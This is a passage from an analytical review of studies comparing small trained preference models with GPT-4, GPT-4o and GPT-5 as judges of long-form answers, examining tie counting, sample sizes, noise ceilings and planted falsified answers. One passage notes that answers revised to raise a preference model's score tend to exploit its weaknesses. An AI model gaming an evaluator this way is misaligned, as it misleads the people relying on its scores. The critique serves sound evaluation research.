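Before training, human annotators compared samples of each kind of pair. The researchers dropped any kind in which annotators preferred the intended winner less than 70% of the time. For example, they dropped the direct comparison of ChatGPT's answers with and without web passages, because annotators preferred the answer with passages only 57.4% of the time. Human preferences therefore affected the training data as well as the final test.

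### Nine comparisons

The test used 500 questions that call for research and have no single right answer, such as how deforestation affects animals. Several models answered them, including GPT-4, ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B, a small open model. Some answers used web searches, and in one condition GPT-4 corrected what Vicuna had written after searching.

At least three annotators judged each pair of answers on a six-point scale with no tie option, and the majority's choice became the gold label. Fleiss' kappa was 0.42. If that figure measures agreement on which answer was better, and the first and second answers won about equally often, two annotators agreed on about 71% of pairs.

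GPT-4 received all the answers to a question together, wrote a critique of each and scored them. The preference model scored each answer separately. This is how often each matched the gold label:

| First answer | Second answer | People preferred the first | Small model agreed | GPT-4 agreed | GPT-4 ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 94.0% | 82.0% | 92.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4's correction of Vicuna | 79.6% | 73.2% | 72.8% | 4.1% |
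| GPT-4 | GPT-4 with search | 74.4% | 66.4% | 69.9% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4's correction of Vicuna | GPT-4 with search | 45.2% | 60.8% | 58.9% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4's correction of Vicuna | Vicuna with search | 76.0% | 64.4% | 64.6% | 16.3% |
| GPT-4 with search | Vicuna with search | 82.4% | 63.2% | 47.6% | 20.3% |
| Vicuna with search | ChatGPT | 52.8% | 60.0% | 65.5% | 1.6% |
| Vicuna with search | Vicuna | 59.5% | 65.4% | 67.3% | 4.6% |
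| Vicuna | ChatGPT | 31.2% | 67.2% | 47.2% | 17.5% |
| All pairs | | | 66.8% | 65.4% | 8.9% |

GPT-4 is ahead in five of the nine rows, though by only 0.2 points in one of them. The small model's overall lead comes mainly from two rows, the one comparing GPT-4 with search to Vicuna with search and the one comparing Vicuna to ChatGPT. GPT-4 also gave the most ties in these two rows. Combining the other seven rows gives GPT-4 a lead of 69.9% to 67.2%.

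### How GPT-4's ties count

The paper does not specify how it counts GPT-4's ties. The gold labels contain no ties, so a tie cannot match a label, and the simplest reading is that each tie counts as a miss. The two rows with the most ties support this reading. Of the pairs GPT-4 decided in those rows, it agreed with the majority on 57% to 60% if ties were counted as misses, but on fewer than half if ties were left out.

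Tossing a coin when two scores are equal gives the right answer half the time on average. Giving GPT-4 half credit for its ties raises its score to 65.4 + 8.9/2, or about 69.9%, three points above the small model. GPT-4 would then lead in seven of the nine rows. It would still trail by 5 points in the row comparing GPT-4 with search to Vicuna with search, and by 11 points in the row comparing Vicuna to ChatGPT, so ties don't explain all of its deficit in those two rows.

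This correction assumes that ties were counted as misses, but other columns in the same table weaken that assumption. Ties make up about 17% of cases in the columns that show how often GPT-4 preferred each answer, nearly twice the 8.9% in the agreement columns. The paper doesn't explain the difference. GPT-4's preferences may come from a larger set of answers than the annotators judged.

The ties also come partly from how the researchers used GPT-4. It saw all the answers at once, which they describe as an advantage because it could compare them. Because it scored the answers, it could easily give two of them the same score, which it couldn't have done if it had been shown two answers and had to name a winner.

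### Luck and an easy rule

The small model's scores in eight rows are all multiples of 0.4 points, which fits 250 pairs per row, because one pair in 250 is worth 0.4 points. The remaining row, Vicuna with and without search, fits about 500 pairs. These sizes reproduce the overall scores and the overall tie rate, so the test probably had about 2,500 pairs.

The small model's lead of 1.4 points then amounts to about 35 pairs. Its standard error depends on how often only one of the two evaluators matched the label, which the paper does not report. If their successes were unrelated, this would happen on about 45% of pairs, and the standard error would be 1.3 points. At 30% of pairs, it would be 1.1 points. Either way, the lead is close to one standard error, so it could easily be luck. The real uncertainty is larger because the 2,500 pairs come from only 500 questions, an average of at least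 five per question, and pairs that share a question are not independent.

Suppose a program ignored the text and always picked the kind of answer that people favored in that row, such as GPT-4 over ChatGPT or ChatGPT over Vicuna. It would match 70.2% of the labels, or 71.4% if every row counted equally. This isn't a fair competitor, because it needs the human results to know which system to favor. But it shows how high an evaluator could score by recognizing which system wrote an answer.

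The rule did worse than both evaluators in the three rows where people were most evenly divided. Those rows, with about 1,000 pairs, best test whether an evaluator can judge individual answers. GPT-4 matched 64.8% of the labels in these rows and the small model matched 62.9%, before any correction for ties.

A rule that reverses the choices of a partly trained model does almost as well. The version of the small model trained only on upvotes and relevance pairs matched just 34.2% of the labels, so always making the opposite choice would match 65.8%, slightly more than GPT-4's published score. This rule also uses hindsight, but its success suggests that the preferred answers shared some trait that the partly trained model had learned to score low. That version ranked GPT-4's answers lowest on average and those of text-davinci-003, a weaker OpenAI model, highest. The trait could be length or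 style.

The noise ceiling does not explain why both evaluators scored in the mid-60s. If annotators' mistakes were independent and all pairs were equally hard, a kappa of 0.42 would put the ceiling for a three-person majority label at about 92%. This estimate does not account for mistakes the annotators shared, and the paper contains evidence of such mistakes.

### Falsified and off-topic answers

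Rosset and colleagues checked their training pairs by asking both annotators and GPT-4 which answer was better. Some pairs contained planted errors. To make them, ChatGPT took an answer it had written with web passages, listed the claims, falsified some of them believably and rewrote the answer to fit the false claims. In other pairs, one answer was for a similar but different question.

| Intended winner | Intended loser | Annotators chose the winner | GPT-4 chose the winner |
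|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT answer with web passages | Falsified answer | 74.5% | 93.2% |
| ChatGPT answer without passages | Falsified answer | 71.9% | 89.7% |
| Top-voted human answer | Falsified answer | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| Top-voted human answer | Answer to a different question | 73.9% | 93.1% |
| ChatGPT answer without passages | Answer to a different question | 85.5% | 93.5% |

The 61.0% is less alarming than it looks because ChatGPT wrote the falsified answer and a forum user wrote the other, so the two also differ in style and completeness. Before falsification, annotators preferred ChatGPT's answer with web passages to the top-voted human one 63.3% of the time. Falsification lowered that to 39.0%, so many annotators did respond to the errors. Some of the others may have judged a fuller answer with a few false claims more useful than a short one, or the forum answer may have had mistakes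 of its own.

The comparison between ChatGPT's answer with web passages and the falsified version is cleaner, because one text is a rewritten copy of the other. Annotators still chose the falsified one about a quarter of the time. Some of the planted errors may not have mattered. In a published example, someone asks for an English equivalent of the saying "only iron can cut iron". The original answer proposes "it takes one to know one", and the falsified version changes the last word to "none". The original answer is doubtful too, so a reader could reasonably rate the two about the same. In another example, the falsified answer says that transporting coffee pods pollutes the air "but in a good way", which a careful reader should catch.

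The off-topic answers have innocent explanations too. The researchers looked for questions similar to the original, though they tried to exclude paraphrases, so a popular answer to one of these questions can sometimes help more than a poor answer to the original. Many of the Stack Exchange questions were also technical, and annotators without the relevant background may not have noticed that an answer about one software problem did not solve another.

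GPT-4 may have seen these Stack Exchange discussions in training, as the researchers suspect. The falsified answers also came from another OpenAI model, which may have left traces that GPT-4 could recognize. Even with these advantages, the 19-point gap on the cleanest test is hard to dismiss. If GPT-4 was right on 93.2% of such pairs and annotators on 74.5%, with independent mistakes, the two would agree on only 71% of them. Most of the points GPT-4 lost would come from pairs that it judged correctly and the annotators got wrong.

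It is unclear how far this applies to the 500 research questions, because their subjects are more general and a majority vote of three annotators should override some individual mistakes. In the comparison of GPT-4 with ChatGPT, at least one annotator marked ChatGPT's research answer as too broad in 46.0% of pairs and as inaccurate in only 5.6%. The answers may have contained few errors, or the annotators may have missed some. Either way, the labels seem to depend more on scope than on accuracy.

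The paper reports the small model's accuracy on three kinds of constructed pair, but not on pairs with a falsified answer. The model's agreement with the annotators therefore does not show whether it can spot a false claim as well as GPT-4 did.

### Whose standards the small model learned

The annotators' guidelines contained, word for word, the definitions of usefulness, relevance, truthfulness, groundedness and thoroughness from which the researchers derived the training pairs. Training and testing an evaluator on the same standard is legitimate, but the result then shows agreement with people who followed these guidelines, and other readers may want something else. GPT-4's judging instructions contained a shortened version of the same principles, but only the small model had trained on pairs derived from them.

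WebGPT's labels, which were collected under other people's instructions, provide a test on 17,622 pairs with a clear preference. The small model matched the label on 58.1% of pairs, while always choosing the longer answer matched it on 56.7%. With so many pairs, the difference is probably real, but it is very small. WebGPT's workers also judged the quality of the sources, which may explain part of the poor result. A preference model from the OpenAssistant project scored 76.5%, but its training data included WebGPT data. The paper gives no score for GPT-4 on this test.

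The small model beat GPT-4 by a much wider margin at ranking forum answers. Rosset and colleagues measured this with mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 point if the model ranks the top-voted answer first, 1/2 if second and 1/3 if third, then averages over questions. The small model scored 0.646 on Stack Exchange and 0.536 on ELI5, while GPT-4 scored 0.455 and 0.396.

For this task, the model mainly had to learn to reject off-topic answers. Each list contained about four real answers to the question and about 40 answers to similar questions. Trained on upvotes alone, the model scored 0.312 and 0.111. Adding the relevance pairs raised these scores to 0.643 and 0.545, as high as the fully trained model's. GPT-4 had no such training and had to rank the whole list in a single reply. When it compared just two answers, it rejected the off-topic one more than 90% of the time.

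The researchers also used a preference model to write some of the answers in the main test. Vicuna with search made small changes and kept those that raised the preference model's score. This could have favored the small model's choices or made them worse, since text revised to raise an evaluator's score tends to exploit its weaknesses. The small model chose these answers too often in two rows. It preferred Vicuna with search to GPT-4 with search in 35% of cases, while people did so in 18%. Against GPT-4's corrected version of the same answer, the figures were 41% and 24%.

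### What the first result supports

The small model agreed with this group of annotators about as often as GPT-4 did when GPT-4 scored several answers at once and the researchers did not break its ties. That was a considerable achievement for a model of its size in 2023, and the model could be useful for cheap, repeated scoring of similar answers. But the data do not show that it judged better than GPT-4. Giving half credit for ties would put GPT-4 ahead, and GPT-4 was far better than the annotators at finding planted errors.

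The effect of the training data is much clearer than the comparison with GPT-4:

| Training pairs | Agreement with the gold labels |
|---|---|
| Upvotes only | 38.3% |
| With relevance pairs | 34.2% |
| With groundedness pairs as well | 56.5% |
| With truthfulness and relevant-evidence pairs as well | 65.9% |
| With thoroughness pairs as well | 66.8% |

In more than 60% of pairs, a model trained only on upvotes chose the answer that people had rejected. This is strong evidence that forum votes, at least without other training data, are a poor guide to people's preferences between LLM-written answers. The groundedness pairs brought the largest improvement. They were also the first to include answers by ChatGPT, so the model may have learned from them to value evidence, but also that LLM-written text can be good. Rosset and colleagues attribute part of the upvotes' failure to differences in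 style.

Style may still affect the fully trained model. It ranked ChatGPT's combined answer above the top-voted human answer in 97.4% of test pairs, while annotators preferred the combined answer in 80.3% of the pairs they checked. The samples differ, but the near-perfect score suggests the model detects the style of such answers.

### Nine ratings against GPT-4o

Jahan and colleagues used logistic regression, a simple method that assigns each feature a fixed weight. For every pair, it takes the difference between the two answers' ratings on each feature, multiplies each difference by its weight and adds the results. The total determines the probability that people preferred the first answer. These are the features and their weights:

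| Feature | What produced the rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | LLM | 0.59 |
| Completeness | LLM | 0.41 |
| Relevance | LLM | −0.31 |
| Conciseness | Word statistics | 0.17 |
| Use of examples | LLM | 0.12 |
| Fluency | LLM | 0.09 |
| Factuality | LLM-based check of claims | 0.05 |
| Specificity | Trained classifier | 0.04 |
| Grammar | Grammar checker | −0.04 |

The linear model's last step is a simple weighted sum, but six of the nine ratings it combines require an LLM to read each answer, including the three with the largest weights. The result therefore shows that a weighted sum of separate ratings can predict the labels about as well as asking an LLM for one overall verdict, not that a program needing little compute can replace an LLM judge.

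GPT-4o's lead over the linear model, 69.4% to 68.3%, could easily be due to chance. The paper describes the test set as 15% of 5,074 pairs, which would be 761, but elsewhere gives 1,416. The larger number must be closer to correct, because GPT-4o's 419 reported mistakes would be more than half of 761. On 1,416 pairs, GPT-4o leads by about 17, and the standard error of that lead is roughly 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points. GPT-4o's published score also uses the majority of three answers at the most predictable setting. With a single answer at a more random setting, it scored 68.2%, just below the linear model.

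About 70% of the sample comes from the SHP-2 dataset, whose labels are upvotes filtered by the timing rule. Chatbot Arena and the collection by Xu and colleagues supplied 750 pairs each. The linear model therefore mainly reflects what forum readers vote for.

Its weight for factuality is strikingly small compared with its weight for coherence. If the weights apply to ratings from 1 to 5, as the paper's description suggests, an answer rated one point higher than its competitor for coherence has a 64% chance of winning when all else is equal. An answer with the highest factuality rating has only a 55% chance of beating one with the lowest.

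This doesn't prove that readers ignore facts. The automatic check may measure accuracy badly, or the two answers to a question may rarely differ much in accuracy. Weights are also hard to interpret when features overlap. Taken literally, the negative weight for relevance would mean that people dislike relevant answers. Jahan and colleagues suggest that long, detailed answers get high relevance ratings but lose votes. The LLM's ratings of relevance, coherence and completeness may also measure much the same thing, so that the regression gives two of them too much weight and compensates with a negative weight on the third.

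### Do simple models suffice, or do the labels cap every score?

The near-tie could mean that judging long answers takes little more than a few sensible ratings. When Jahan and colleagues gave GPT-4o the definitions of all nine features, its score rose by only 0.4 points, to 69.8%. The regression already used the same features, so GPT-4o may have had little to add.

The other interpretation is that the labels are too unreliable for any evaluator to score much higher. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 68.3%, Meta's Llama 4 Scout 68.4%, and ModernBERT, a small language model fine-tuned on the sample, 66.4%. It would be odd for such different systems to have nearly the same ability, but noisy labels would make their scores similar even if their abilities differed.

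GPT-4o, Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash have nearly the same agreement with the labels, but other results in the paper suggest that the LLMs differ more than these scores imply. A consistent judge that prefers answer A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. GPT-4o violated this rule in 4.7% of tests, Llama 4 Scout in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 15.3%.

But these contradictions also show that the judges make mistakes, so the labels can't account for every mismatch. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 69% to roughly 62% when the researchers changed a few characters in important words but kept the answers readable. The upvote labels seem to contain predictable information that GPT-4o didn't use here, since the preference model trained on SHP matched over 70% of that dataset's labels, though partly by learning what forum users like.

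Newer models have not clearly done better on such labels. In *Towards Spec Learning* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1 each matched the gold label on 65% of 40 Stack Exchange pairs. This is consistent with the labels limiting how high agreement can go, but with only 40 pairs the margin of error is about 15 points.

The second interpretation seems stronger for the comparison between evaluators, even if it doesn't explain all their mistakes. A better test would report agreement separately for votes and expert labels, and show whether the linear model and GPT-4o miss the same pairs. If they miss different ones, at least some of the mistakes must come from the evaluators themselves. Jahan and colleagues report a single score for the whole mixture and advise against treating human preference labels as absolute truth.

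### Claims against newer models

GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now several generations old, so neither result shows how small evaluators compare with the best current LLMs. GPT-4o is still a common baseline, though. *RightDiff* (November 2026) compares its method for training evaluators with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) includes GPT-4o among the general LLMs it tests, and trained models that score each answer directly take most of the top places.

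*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes a comparable claim about GPT-5. The team trained two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models to write a weighted rubric for each question. A separate judge LLM rates two research reports against the rubric, and the report with the higher weighted average wins. Training rewarded rubrics that scored the report people preferred higher than the other. The trained models matched 65.2% and 65.7% of the gold labels, while GPT-5 matched 60.8% when it wrote the rubrics and 59.9% when it compared the reports directly.

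All these percentages fit a test set of 574 pairs, so the best Qwen3 model matched 28 more labels than GPT-5's rubrics did. The margin of error for this 4.9-point lead is about 4.5 to 5.6 points, depending on how often the two differed. The lead is better evidence than the 1.4-point lead over GPT-4, but still borderline.

The Qwen3 models also had an advantage because they were trained on about 4,500 pairs from the same dataset, labelled by the same group of 16 experts, while GPT-5 had no examples of these experts' choices. Before training, the better Qwen3 model scored 58.5%, below GPT-5. The lead therefore shows that training on a group's preferences helps to predict them, which is useful for serving that group. The small models also relied on Qwen3-235B to apply their rubrics during training, and it has about eight times as many parameters as the larger rubric writer.

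Lv and colleagues conclude that their model has closed most of the gap to a practical upper bound of 71.4%, the rate at which two experts agreed. But that figure compares single experts, while the gold label is the majority vote of three. All three agreed on 57.8% of pairs and two outvoted one on the rest, so a single expert matched the majority in 57.8 + (2/3) × 42.2, or about 86%, of cases. This figure is somewhat inflated because each expert's own vote counts toward the majority. If the experts' mistakes were independent, a perfect evaluator would match the majority about 92% of the time. Ambiguous pairs may explain some of the model's mistakes, but it has much more room for improvement than a 71.4% bound would leave.

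In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) report evaluators that exceeded this supposed limit. They trained small classifiers to predict human labels from the internal activity of 50 LLM judges. On MT-Bench, the classifiers matched 75.6% of the labels on average, while people agreed with each other only 64.6% of the time.

Their study also suggests why small trained evaluators so often beat large untrained ones. On all eight benchmarks they tested, a classifier trained on the labels matched more of them than the judge's own verdicts did. The advantage was largest where answer length alone predicted the labels well. On JudgeBench, where length barely predicts the labels, the classifier did no better than a judge whose verdicts were averaged over both orders of the answers. Training can thus teach an evaluator patterns specific to a particular benchmark, but it can also teach more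 than that. On the misleading pairs in LLMBar, the classifiers still scored 68.6% after Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, while the judges' own verdicts scored 45.6%.

Some 2026 papers train an evaluator on a large LLM's judgments or measure it against them, instead of trying to outperform the LLM. *How2Everything* (2026) trained an evaluator with 8 billion parameters on 73,000 of GPT-5's judgments about whether how-to instructions contained a failure. On a human-labelled set, the evaluator agreed with GPT-5 90.5% of the time and with the human majority 80.5% of the time. The paper presents the evaluator as a cheaper alternative to GPT-5, which is easier to defend than a claim that it beats GPT-5.

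In *Judge Like Human Examiners*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report higher correlations "with human annotations", but the gold rankings in their main comparison come from GPT-4o. They reduced noise by keeping only answers that GPT-4o had ranked far apart, and they checked the method's reliability separately. Still, matching GPT-4o's rankings can't show that an evaluator judges better than GPT-4o.

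Clear reporting would make claims of this kind easier to check. *CompareDR* (2026), which evaluates research reports, predicts a tie when two reports' scores differ by less than one point, counts ties as a third verdict, and calculates confidence intervals by resampling whole questions. Its human comparison has only 80 pairs, so an agreement score of 60% would have a margin of error of about 11 points. But the paper states its tie rule and sample size, so readers don't have to infer them from the decimals.
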